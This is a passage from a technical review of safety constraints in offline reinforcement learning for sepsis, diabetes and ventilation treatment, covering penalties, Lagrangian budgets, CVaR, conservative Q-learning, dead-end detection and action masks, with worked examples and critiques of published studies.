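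The way the program groups patients may also have weakened the penalty. If the retrained program kept the original 750 groups, it gave everyone in a group the same recommendation. Suppose clinicians often gave no treatment in a certain group, and blood pressure was below 55 in one in ten of these cases. The average penalty for giving no treatment would then be only 3 points. The policy would keep recommending no treatment for the whole group, and every patient with low pressure would add an unsafe choice to the count.

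The clinicians' count is an imperfect baseline because some of the 21,489 choices were deliberate and reasonable. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited treatment at the end of life, but they accept that some remained. They also note that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages.

The retrained policy recommended low vasopressor doses more often than before, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a probable correction of untreated low blood pressure. But any vasopressor dose above zero avoids the first penalty, whether or not it raises the patient's pressure. The policy avoided the defined hazard slightly more often, but the counts don't measure whether patients would have been better treated.

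The retrained policy had an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty improved safety without substantially reducing performance. They also warn that the two policies' values are based on different rewards, since only the retrained policy loses points for unsafe choices. The 9.5-point difference could come from about one penalty for every three patients, with survival unchanged. If survival still scored +100 and death −100, it could equally come from a survival rate almost five percentage points lower, with no penalties. Scoring both policies on survival alone and reporting violations separately would have distinguished between these explanations.

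### Setting a budget instead of a penalty

A *constrained Markov decision process* limits violations separately from the reward, which avoids the search for the right number of points. Nambiar and colleagues gave the diabetes problem this form. For a single rule, let J_r(π) be the expected total reward per patient under policy π, J_c(π) the expected total cost of violations, and d the budget that J_c may not exceed. If each violation counts as 1, d is the maximum average number of violations per patient, which clinicians can debate more easily than a penalty in points. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) uses this form for sepsis and adds a safeguard that keeps the policy close to treatments in the records.

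The usual way to solve the problem is to combine reward and cost in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The penalty λ is now a variable, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, which training adjusts along with the policy. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, training alternates between two updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \big[\, J_r(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\, J_c(\pi_\theta) \,\big]$$

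$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_\theta) - d)\big)$$

The first line improves the policy at the current penalty. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to θ raises the bracketed score fastest, and α sets the step size. The second line raises the penalty when violations exceed the budget and lowers the penalty when they fall below it, and η sets how fast the penalty changes.

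To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the policy always chooses whichever of the two treatments scores higher, with Q-values of 62 for the forbidden treatment and 40 for the permitted one, d = 0.1 and η = 10. The multiplier λ starts at 0, so the policy chooses the forbidden treatment. The cost is 1, which exceeds the budget by 0.9, so λ rises by 9 per round. After three rounds λ is 27, the forbidden treatment scores 62 − 27 = 35, and the policy switches to the permitted one. The cost is now 0, so λ falls by 1 per round. Once λ is below 22, the policy switches back and the cycle repeats. The policy ends up choosing the forbidden treatment in about one round in ten, which matches the budget.

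This oscillation comes from the problem as stated as well as from the algorithm. When λ is 22, both treatments score 40, and the best policy within the budget gives the forbidden treatment to a random 10% of these patients. Its average value is 0.1 × 62 + 0.9 × 40 = 42.2, compared with 40 for a policy that never breaks the rule. Few clinicians would accept it, because two identical patients could receive different treatments by chance. If the program keeps only the policy from the final round, the treatment may depend on when training stopped. Setting d = 0 avoids both outcomes in this example because λ can then never fall. It rises by 10 per round until it reaches 30, then stays there because the violations have ended.

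Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, apply the method to simulated sepsis patients. For each patient, a neural network has learned from that person's record how the body responds to treatment. The cost at each decision is the number of limits the patient exceeds, out of three: a maximum vasopressor dose, lactate of 4.0 mmol/L, and a blood oxygen saturation that has fallen to 88%. The budget is an average of 0.1 per decision. To update the policy, they score each treatment by

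$$A^{\lambda} = \frac{A^{r} - \lambda A^{c}}{1 + \lambda}$$

where A^r is how much more reward the treatment brings than the policy's average in that state, and A^c is how much more cost. Suppose a treatment brings 6 points more reward and 2 points more cost than average. With λ = 1 its score is 2, so training makes it more likely. With λ = 4 its score is −0.4, so training makes it less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as the multiplier rises.

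The multiplier also needs enough time to rise. Wang and colleagues set η to 0.05 and train for 200,000 simulated decisions in batches of 2,048, which allows about 98 updates of λ. If the average cost stays at 0.5, each update adds 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so λ rises by only about 2 during training. If breaking a limit gains more reward than that, training ends with the policy still over budget. Including a limit in the objective doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will meet it, so researchers have to measure the policy's cost afterwards.

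In a simulator, the program can measure the cost by trying treatments, but with records alone it often has to estimate the cost. For the four diabetes rules, it can compute the immediate cost of any treatment exactly, because a violation depends only on the patient's measurements and the drug. If the cost comes from a later condition such as high lactate, the program needs a second set of Q-values that predict future cost. Like the ordinary Q-values, these are least reliable for rare treatments. For example, if clinicians gave a treatment six times and nothing went wrong, its estimated cost is zero.

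### What an average limit permits

An average limit of 0.1 violations per patient allows ten violations among 100 patients. The limit is met whether all ten occur in one patient or ten patients have one each, although if the violations are overdoses, the first case is far more dangerous.

The violations are also unlikely to be spread evenly. The algorithm uses its limited budget where breaking the rule raises the estimated reward most. These may be cases where the rule fits the patient badly, but they may also be cases where the Q-values are most inflated, and then the budget goes to the treatments with the weakest evidence.

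How strict a cost limit is also depends on whether it applies per decision or per patient. In MedGym, the limit of 0.1 is an average per decision, and each simulated patient has 20 decisions, so it allows an average of two violations per patient. That is 20 times as many as a limit of 0.1 per patient would allow.

The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the danger can fall very unevenly across patients. They trained a single shared policy with a Lagrangian and tested it on 70 simulated patients left out of training. With decisions at fixed intervals, lactate stayed below 4.0 for 89% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between patients. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 31 points, which would occur if every patient were safe either all of the time or none of it. Nearly all the patients must therefore have been close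 to one extreme or the other, with roughly nine in ten safe almost throughout and one in ten having dangerous lactate almost throughout.

Policies trained separately for each patient did better, at 97% with a standard deviation of 13 points. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that one policy has to serve patients who respond differently. But Wang and colleagues trained each of these policies on a simulator built from the patient's complete record, which doesn't exist when treatment begins. They present the result as an upper bound on what personalisation could achieve. They also trained each policy only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

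### Limits on the worst cases

One answer is to limit the cost among the worst-affected patients. *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost in the worst fraction β of cases. If Z is the number of violations in a patient's course of treatment, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \min_{\nu}\ \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ Z - \nu)\big] \Big\}$$

The number ν that gives the minimum marks where the worst cases begin. For whole groups of patients, the formula amounts to sorting them by number of violations and averaging the worst. With β = 5%, these are the worst five patients out of 100:

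| Ten violations among 100 patients | Average over all patients | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in each of ten patients | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ten violations in one patient | 0.1 | 2 |

A limit of 1 on the worst 5% accepts the first pattern and rejects the second, while a limit on the average does not distinguish between them. With β = 1% the difference is larger, with a value of 1 for the first pattern and 10 for the second. Designers can use this measure in place of J_c in the Lagrangian, and training then adjusts ν as well.

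The main drawback is that it needs much more data. Of 2,000 patient records, only 100 belong to the worst 5%, and fewer still will involve the treatments the new policy prefers. The measure also does not specify which patients are worst affected. If a designer is worried about people with kidney failure, a separate limit for that group is more direct.

Largely the same team that built MedGym limits the probability of harm instead. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, require that a patient's entire course of treatment stays safe with high probability:

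$$P\big(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for all } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here α is the accepted risk of at least one unsafe moment, and T is the length of treatment. The condition also covers the time between decisions, when nobody is adjusting the dose. The method checks the patient only when a decision is due, but adds a margin for how far the patient's state might drift before the next decision. It also divides the accepted risk among the decisions. For a total risk of 5% over eight decisions, the mathematical guarantee allows each check a risk of at most 0.05/16, or about 0.3%.

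In a simulator of one sepsis patient, a constrained policy that also chose when to make its decisions stayed safe in all 500 test runs. With evenly spaced decisions, the same training algorithm stayed safe in only 0.6% of runs. The lactate limit in this test was 8.5 mmol/L, more than twice the limit in MedGym. Lactate averaged 6.2 mmol/L under the policy that chose its decision times, so it would have failed MedGym's limit. The experiment also used a fixed safety margin instead of the one derived in the theory, and counted safety only after an initial period. A limit on the probability of failure also doesn't account for severity, since one brief breach counts the same as ten long ones. Conditional value at risk does account for it.

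An average reward, like an average cost, can hide uneven results. Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that two treatments can have the same expected outcome when one is stable and the other offers a chance of full recovery but a high risk of harm. Their program learns the whole distribution of possible outcomes for each patient, penalises large differences between similar patients, and uses the patient who does best in each group as the model for the rest. In a case study of US adults with high blood pressure, it increased both the number and the consistency of quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) compared with other reinforcement learning methods. The program makes the benefit of treatment more even but doesn't enforce any particular safety rule.

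### Why absolute contraindications need more than a penalty

Even a worst-case limit is too weak for a treatment that a patient must never receive, such as a drug that has caused them a severe allergic reaction. Zhao argues that limits on expected cost may not be enough when a violation is rare but severe, and that the program may need to block the individual treatment.

One reason is that the program learns a penalty only from examples. If the designers subtract points from recorded decisions, as Festor and colleagues did, the program has fewer penalised examples to learn from when clinicians follow a rule more closely. Clinicians in the Singapore diabetes records, for example, hardly ever broke the four rules. If clinicians never broke a rule, there are no penalised examples, and a neural network can still produce a high Q-value for the forbidden drug that nothing in the data will lower.

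A very large penalty doesn't solve this and creates new problems. Suppose a rule forbids a treatment for one in ten of the patients in a group who received it. The penalty has to exceed 220 to overcome an average gap of 22 points. The policy then stops giving the treatment to the whole group, including the nine in ten for whom it is allowed. With a neural network, a few scores of −10,000 can also dominate the training error, so the network learns less about the small differences between ordinary treatments.

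None of this learning is necessary if the program can check the rule beforehand and remove the treatment, as it can with metformin.

Some rules have exceptions, such as for patients with brain haemorrhages who need high blood pressure. This is the best argument for using a penalty here, but writing the exception into the rule is safer, because a penalty lets the policy break the rule whenever the estimated benefit is large enough, whether or not the patient has a haemorrhage.

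### Where a penalty suits a guideline

Penalties and rewards are better suited to goals, such as a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg in septic shock, which no dose can guarantee. If a program removed every treatment that might miss the target, the sickest patients could have no options left. A score can instead rank the available treatments by how close they are likely to bring the patient to the goal. Penalties and rewards also suit weak recommendations, because the guideline panel expects clinicians to depart from them for some patients.

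The shape of the reward matters as much as its size. In a second MedGym setting, for patients with dangerously low blood pressure, Wang and colleagues give 1 point whenever mean arterial pressure is between 65 and 80. Below 65 the reward is

$$r = \max\!\Big(-2,\ 1 - \Big(\frac{\text{MAP} - 65}{12.5}\Big)^2\Big)$$

where MAP is the mean arterial pressure, and above 80 it falls off in the same way. At 60 the patient still scores 0.84, at 55 only 0.36, and at 40 the minimum of −2. A small miss therefore costs little and a large one a lot. The flat stretch between 65 and 80 is there for safety. If the reward kept rising with blood pressure, the highest vasopressor dose would score best. A separate term subtracts up to 0.8 points for the dose itself.

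Policies trained with a Lagrangian can still miss this goal. In ten simulated patients left out of training, the two shared policies trained this way kept blood pressure at 65 or above only about 53% of the time.

Choosing the weights between goals is also a medical judgement. Zhao recommends that researchers vary the weights and report how the policy changes. If small changes lead to very different treatments, the recommendations depend heavily on the choice of weights.

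### Clinical targets in ventilation rewards

Recent work on mechanical ventilation relies heavily on rewards of this kind. A ventilator keeps patients alive when they can't breathe well enough themselves, but too much pressure or volume injures the lungs. Survival is a poor measure of how well the ventilator was set because it also depends on the underlying disease, and a survivor may still have damaged lungs. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) had already added an intermediate reward for improving vital signs to the goal of 90-day survival.

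Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, developed a more detailed reward with clinicians, using records of 12,572 patients. Each hour, the patient earns points for every measurement within a safe range:

| Measurement | Safe range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3–7.45 | 2 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mm Hg) | 55–80 | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood (mm Hg) | 28–55 | 2 |
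| Oxygen saturation, blood sample (%) | 88–96 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, skin sensor (%) | 88–96 | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | 60–109 | 1 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70–109 | 1 |

The program adds up the weights of the measurements in range and divides by 12, the sum of all the weights, so an hour with every measurement in range scores 1. It then subtracts 1 for every hour on the ventilator. Without this deduction, it could score higher by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator longer than necessary. A third term rewards *ventilator-free days*, roughly the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator in the first month.

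A score built this way can rank dangers in the wrong order, even though clinicians chose the ranges carefully. Too much oxygen can be harmful, but the score deducts 4/12 of a point for a saturation of 97% on both measurements and only 1/12 for a mean arterial pressure of 35, which is immediately life-threatening. Each range is also all or nothing, so the deduction is the same for a pressure of 35 as for one of 59.

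Yousuf and colleagues tested whether their reward made the Q-values reflect the safe ranges. The correlation between a patient's average Q-value and average range score was 0.37, compared with only 0.04 when they combined the same ranges with a final reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, because the large final reward outweighed the hourly points. This shows that the new reward balances its parts better, but not that patients would do better under the resulting policy. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that the program may also still propose unsafe settings if they occur in the records. For the 2026 version, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, they selected the reward by multi-objective optimisation, which compares trade-offs between several goals.

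Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reward improvement instead of time within a range. Survival scores +1 and death −1. At every step in between, the program earns points for reductions in two numbers: APACHE II, a score for how ill the patient is, and driving pressure, the extra pressure that the ventilator applies with each breath. For driving pressure DP, this part of the reward is

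$$0.5 \times \frac{DP_t - DP_{t+1}}{DP_{\max}}$$

where DP_max is the highest value in the data. Added up over a stay, the steps cancel out except for the first and last values, apart from a small effect of discounting. Lungs exposed to a day of very high pressure in the middle of the stay therefore earn about the same as lungs kept at a steady pressure, provided both start and end at the same values. An hourly range score would register the difference.

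Yu and colleagues tested their best policy on 98 digital twins, computer models of the heart and lungs calibrated with hospital data. The three safety targets were enough oxygen in the blood, not too much carbon dioxide, and a peak airway pressure of at most 35 cmH₂O. The policy met all three in 48% of cases and the clinicians' policy in 44%, a difference of about four twins. Values estimated from past records had suggested a much larger advantage, 0.87 against 0.46. A policy trained with Kondrup and colleagues' method also had a high estimated value, 0.79, but met all three targets in only 35% of cases. None of the targets was a separate term in Yu and colleagues' reward.

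## Keeping the policy close to treatments seen in the records

The replica of the AI Clinician recommended a vasopressor and 848 mL of fluid for a patient recovering well from heart surgery, which broke none of the rules described so far. Guideline panels mostly warn against mistakes that doctors are likely to make, and hardly any doctor would have considered this treatment. A learned policy can choose any treatment on its list, including many that nobody has thought to forbid. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) divides ventilator settings into 196 combinations, and although only 164 of them occur in the records, a neural network can still produce a Q-value for each of the other 32.

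Researchers therefore take further limits from the records. The simplest is a cutoff, such as the AI Clinician's exclusion of treatments seen fewer than five times in a state. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* stops the policy from choosing treatments that clinicians were unlikely to give in a given state, and also lowers the estimated values of treatments poorly represented in the records. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that such limits also make a policy easier to evaluate on old records. But because these limits depend on how often clinicians gave a treatment, they can still allow a bad treatment that was common.

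### Conservative Q-learning

A cutoff at five records treats four cases and six cases as completely different. *Conservative Q-learning* instead lowers the scores of unfamiliar treatments gradually during training. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed it on simulated robots and video games, and it has since become a standard method for medical programs. Training looks for the Q-values that minimise

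$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The last part is the ordinary training error, the squared difference between a Q-value and its target y from the Bellman equation. The new part, in front of it, takes the logarithm of the sum, which is a smooth substitute for the highest Q-value in the state (5.02 for Q-values of 5, 1 and 0), and subtracts the average Q-value of the treatments that clinicians gave (the behaviour policy, π_β). The difference is large when the highest Q-value belongs to a treatment that clinicians seldom chose, so training lowers that Q-value. For a common treatment, the logarithm and the average push the Q-value in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

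The weight α sets how strong the effect is. For a closely related version of the method, Kumar and colleagues prove that it amounts to subtracting a penalty from the policy's reward at each decision. If the policy always gives treatment a in state s, the penalty is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

In the heart surgery patient's state, clinicians had given the rare combination 6 times out of 632 and the usual treatment 161 times. The penalty is therefore 104.3α for the rare combination and 2.9α for the usual treatment. Before the penalty, the rare combination scored 100 and the usual treatment about 84. With α = 0.1, the rare combination still ranks first, at 89.6 against 83.7. With α = 0.2, it drops to 79.1 and the usual treatment ranks first, at 83.4.

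A larger α is not always safer. Suppose clinicians gave a third treatment to 5% of these patients, and it is actually 10 points better than the usual one. With α = 0.2, the policy can still choose it. With α = 1, its penalty is 16 points larger than the usual treatment's, so the policy does not choose it. At very high values of α, the policy imitates the clinicians. The right α also depends on the scale of the reward. If survival scored 1 instead of 100, the same α would be a hundred times stronger relative to the reward.

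The penalty depends on the share of patients who received a treatment, so six cases out of 632 get the same penalty as 6,000 out of 632,000. But the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases, and 6,000 could be good evidence. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller α is enough when there is more data, so designers need to choose α again for each set of records.

If α is large enough, the method's estimate of the policy's value, averaged over the treatments the policy might choose, is with high probability no higher than the true value. Estimates for individual treatments can still be too high, particularly for common ones. The proof assumes the state captures what matters about the patient.

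Kondrup and colleagues credit conservative Q-learning with keeping their program's ventilator settings within clinically safe ranges. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses it to set insulin doses, where the margin between helpful and harmful is narrow. But a setting that is common in the records can still be wrong for the patient. Kondrup and colleagues' method also did worse than the clinicians' policy on the digital twins.

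Doses on a continuous scale are harder to handle because two patients rarely get the same amount. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) bases the penalty on the distance to the most similar recorded cases. On sepsis records, a standard method without this penalty learned only to copy clinicians, while the version with it learned a different policy.

### Medical dead-ends

Staying close to what clinicians did is a poor aim if they treated a condition badly. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* and propose learning which treatments to avoid instead of which one is best. A *medical dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The program tries to recognise treatments that lead to such a state while there is still time to choose another.

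It learns two sets of Q-values without discounting. For the first, Q_D, death scores −1 and everything else scores 0. If a treatment has a Q_D of −0.8, the patient's risk of death is 80% even with the best possible care afterwards. In a dead-end, every treatment has a Q_D of −1. For the second set, Q_R, recovery scores +1, so Q_R is the best achievable chance of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy avoids dangerous treatments in proportion to their risk if it respects

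$$\pi(a\mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a. It may choose the treatment in the example at most 20% of the time, and one that is certain to lead to a dead-end never.

This rule is awkward to apply literally. A policy that always gives the same treatment in a given state could only choose treatments with no risk of death, and a patient with sepsis may have no such treatment. In a dead-end, the rule forbids every treatment. Fatemi and colleagues therefore used thresholds. A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is below −0.25 and its Q_R is below 0.75, and a yellow flag if its Q_D is below −0.15 and its Q_R is below 0.85. They flag a patient's state by applying the same thresholds to the median values across all 25 treatments, because the highest value is the most likely to be an overestimate.

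The program was trained on sepsis records from the same Boston hospital as the AI Clinician's and tested on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Among those who died, 32.6% remained under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The program also red-flagged more than 12% of the treatments that dying patients received 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

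Early warnings were less reliable than the low false positive rates suggest. Up to 48 hours before the end of the record, the program identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead-end, and wrongly identified 0.2% of survivors. Because survivors were more than nine times as numerous, the program flagged about five survivors for every eight patients who died. Some patients therefore recovered from states it had labelled dead-ends. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use the flags alone to deny a patient treatment.

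It is also unclear how far the flagged treatments caused the deaths. The estimated values dropped four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have contributed, but doctors also treat patients more aggressively when their condition worsens. In this study, "death" means the last record of a patient who died, which may be when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. A state can therefore look hopeless partly because treatment ended there.

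### Keeping the whole course of treatment within the records

A policy can choose a familiar treatment at every step and still bring the patient into an unfamiliar state. Half a litre of fluid in four hours is common, but the same amount in each of 20 four-hour windows adds up to 10 litres, which is much rarer. Conservative Q-learning penalises unfamiliar treatments but doesn't directly limit which states a series of familiar ones can lead to. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, or OGSRL, adds such a limit.

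Its *guardian* is a classifier, g(s, a), that returns 1 if a combination of state and treatment lies outside the region the records cover, and 0 if it lies inside. The designers estimated how densely recorded cases surround each combination, then set the threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded cases fell outside. A separate model simulates patients. It finds the recorded cases most similar to the current state and treatment, and uses what happened to them to predict the next state. The policy trains on these simulated patients under two kinds of limit. The new one uses the guardian:

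$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le c_g$$

This limits the average discounted number of steps a patient spends outside the recorded region to c_g. Ignoring the discount, if patients spend an average of 0.05 steps outside the region, at most 5% of them ever leave it. A small c_g therefore keeps most courses of treatment inside the region throughout.

The other kind is a cost limit like those in Lagrangian training. It covers oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, which is a warning sign for the kidneys. These limits are needed because the records also contain dangerous conditions. Both kinds of limit are soft constraints.

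The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. This gives much more weight to improvements in patients who are nearly well. A drop from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while a drop from 12 to 6, which matters far more to the patient, adds only 0.08.

### What OGSRL's guarantees assume

OGSRL has two main proven guarantees. First, with enough data, a policy that meets the guardian's limit has a high probability of keeping a patient inside the recorded region for a set number of steps. Second, if training leaves a large enough safety margin, the true average costs stay within their limits and the policy performs nearly as well as the best one available.

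The proofs assume that similar states and treatments lead to similar results, and that recorded cases are fairly dense everywhere inside the region. The designers call the second assumption strong in general, but reasonable here because the policy should avoid sparsely recorded areas. The proofs describe a classifier built from polynomials, while the experiments used an approximation that is easier to compute.

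The amount of data required is a bigger problem. One term in the error bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N h^{2n+m}}}$$

where N is the number of recorded steps, n the number of variables in the state, m the number of treatments, and h sets how similar two cases must be for one to inform the prediction about the other. With 13 variables and two treatments, the exponent is 28. Making the comparison twice as precise would take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many records to keep this term unchanged. The results therefore explain why the method should work with nearly unlimited data, but they don't certify a policy trained on 18,923 intensive care stays.

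The choice of variables matters even more. The 13 variables include oxygen levels, urine output, accumulated fluid and age, but not blood pressure or lactate, although the policy sets vasopressor doses. A patient with a dangerously low mean arterial pressure of 45 mmHg and one with a pressure of 90 mmHg can therefore be in the same state. The guardian would then accept a high vasopressor dose for both, because the records contain such doses for patients like the first. The policy also cannot follow the guideline's target of 65 mmHg.

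### OGSRL's sepsis results

The designers compared versions with and without each safeguard. A recommendation counts as agreeing with the clinician if it is within a set distance of the dose the clinician gave.

| Who chose the treatment | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
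| Simulated patients, physiological limits only | about 0% | no estimate |
| Simulated patients, guardian only | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| Simulated patients, guardian and physiological limits (full OGSRL) | 54.9% | 1.38% |

The clearest result is that, without the guardian, the policy trained on simulated patients recommended doses so erratic that the designers could not estimate mortality. Its average change in vasopressor dose from one window to the next was more than ten times the clinicians'. Full OGSRL, which includes the guardian, changed doses about as much as clinicians did.

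The 78% fall in mortality, from 6.32% to 1.38%, comes from simulating patients with the same kind of nearest-neighbour model that the policy trained on. No real patient received these treatments. If the model wrongly predicts that a treatment saves lives, the policy learns to choose that treatment, and the evaluation counts the false benefit as lives saved. The model also leaves out blood pressure and lactate, so a treatment can appear to improve survival because the patients who received it were less ill.

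In simulation, patients treated by full OGSRL also had about half as many low oxygen readings as the clinicians' patients and 20% fewer low urine readings. Full OGSRL increased treatment in 45% of the cases where either reading was low. The designers count every such increase as appropriate, but extra fluid can worsen low oxygen if it collects in the lungs.

Under conservative Q-learning, however, the guardian raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%, although this difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs. The guardian may have removed useful treatments, or the lower estimate may have been too optimistic because it relied on states with few similar records, but the simulation can't distinguish between these explanations.

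The designers acknowledge that their approach may miss better treatments outside current practice, and that clinicians may distrust a boundary based on statistics instead of medical reasons. The designers also assume that clinicians' individual decisions are mostly safe, even if their long-term strategy is not the best. The main objection to all these methods is to that assumption.

### Copying the withdrawal of care

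When a patient is dying, doctors and family may decide to stop life-prolonging treatment and concentrate on comfort. Doctors then reduce vasopressors, often while lactate is very high. In the records, this looks like a decision to treat the sickest patients less. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) examined whether a program can learn this pattern as if it were good treatment.

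One study compared two neural networks trained on the Boston sepsis records. MedDT learned only by imitation, predicting the clinician's next dose from the patient's measurements, the earlier doses and the total future reward. HCT-RL doesn't take earlier doses as input. It uses conservative Q-learning, gives less weight to very common treatments during training, and also learns to predict the patient's next state.

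On standard measures MedDT was better. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL. Its estimated value from past records was also slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. Ren and Liao then changed selected measurements in the test patients' records and observed how the recommended doses responded. They call these tests *counterfactual clinical audits*:

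- The first audit adds random noise to creatinine, which Ren and Liao consider unimportant for these doses, and measures how much the recommendation changes. The average change was 0.060 for MedDT and 0.032 for HCT-RL.
- The second sets lactate to 15 levels, from two standard deviations below average to five above, and leaves everything else unchanged. The sepsis guideline supports using lactate to guide treatment, so treatment should increase as lactate rises.
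- The third lowers blood pressure in ten steps, first alone and then together with a rising heart rate and rising lactate. The vasopressor dose should increase faster in the second case, because the patient is in greater danger.

In the second audit, HCT-RL increased treatment with each rise in lactate, by about 10% in total. MedDT reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly reversed the reduction at the most extreme levels. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for MedDT, where +1 means treatment always rises with lactate and −1 means it always falls. In the third audit, HCT-RL responded more strongly when the other signs worsened too, while MedDT's response was nearly the same whether or not they did. On a newer set of records from the same hospital, MedDT gave lower vasopressor doses to the patients with more signs of shock.

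### How far the audits support the objection

The study shows convincingly that a model can imitate clinicians closely and still respond to lactate in the wrong direction. The evidence that withdrawal of care was the cause is weaker. Ren and Liao inferred this explanation because their records had no labels for comfort care. They could have tested it by excluding patients who received comfort care and retraining MedDT.

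The study also doesn't show that conservative Q-learning copies harmful patterns, since MedDT, which failed, used plain imitation, and HCT-RL, which passed, used conservative Q-learning. The two models differ in several other ways, so it is unclear which change helped. HCT-RL weights treatments by how common they are, which doesn't distinguish a dose reduction for a dying patient from one for a recovering patient. Hiding earlier doses may have mattered more, because MedDT could see them and continue a reduction that a doctor had begun. But a policy can't respect a limit on dose changes without the previous dose, so designers who hide it from the network would have to enforce that limit separately.

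The audits also have weaknesses. A doctor might have good reason to change a patient's fluids because of creatinine, which indicates kidney function. The lactate audit combines fluid and vasopressor into one number, so it doesn't show which of them MedDT reduced. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the response, so a total increase of 0.1% could also score +1.00. Very high lactate with otherwise unchanged measurements is rare in real patients, so the audit tests the networks where they have little data. The lactate result comes from one training run per network, and Ren and Liao report no lactate result for the newer records. They say that failing one audit is a reason not to use a policy, but that passing all three doesn't show that patients would benefit.

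The underlying problem is *confounding*, which occurs when something missing from the state influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Limiting the policy to familiar treatments doesn't correct this, because a misleading pattern can be very common in the records. Zhao makes the same point about offline methods in general, saying that researchers still need to ask why clinicians chose a treatment and which relevant variables are missing. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) likewise treats scarce data and confounding as separate problems.

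Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested five families of offline algorithms with 14 reward designs on records of 44,894 stroke patients. Policies appeared to do better than physicians, but the final reward partly reflected how ill patients had been at the start. With this influence removed, the policies appeared to do worse than physicians.

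*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends estimating how much an unrecorded factor could change the result, and acting on a recommendation only if it still looks beneficial under cautious assumptions. Withdrawal of care can be addressed more directly. Fatemi and colleagues found discussions of "comfort measures only" in the doctors' notes from the Boston hospital, so designers could search the notes for such decisions and leave out everything recorded afterwards. The program would then never learn from the dose reductions made when care was withdrawn.

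## Removing forbidden treatments from the choice

An *action filter* deletes forbidden treatments from the list before the program chooses one, so their Q-values no longer matter. Nambiar and colleagues write the filtered policy as

$$\pi_c(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A_F(s)} Q(s,a)$$

where A_F(s) is the feasible set and "arg max" picks out the treatment with the highest Q-value. The policy recommends the best permitted treatment however far a forbidden one outscores it, so designers have no penalty to tune.

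Programmers usually store the filter as a *mask*, a table with a 1 for each permitted combination of state and treatment and a 0 for each forbidden one. *VAM* (2026), a study that uses masks to train chess-playing models, notes that as the penalty for a forbidden move grows without limit, the best policy stops choosing such moves. A mask therefore has the effect of an infinite penalty without adding huge negative scores to training.

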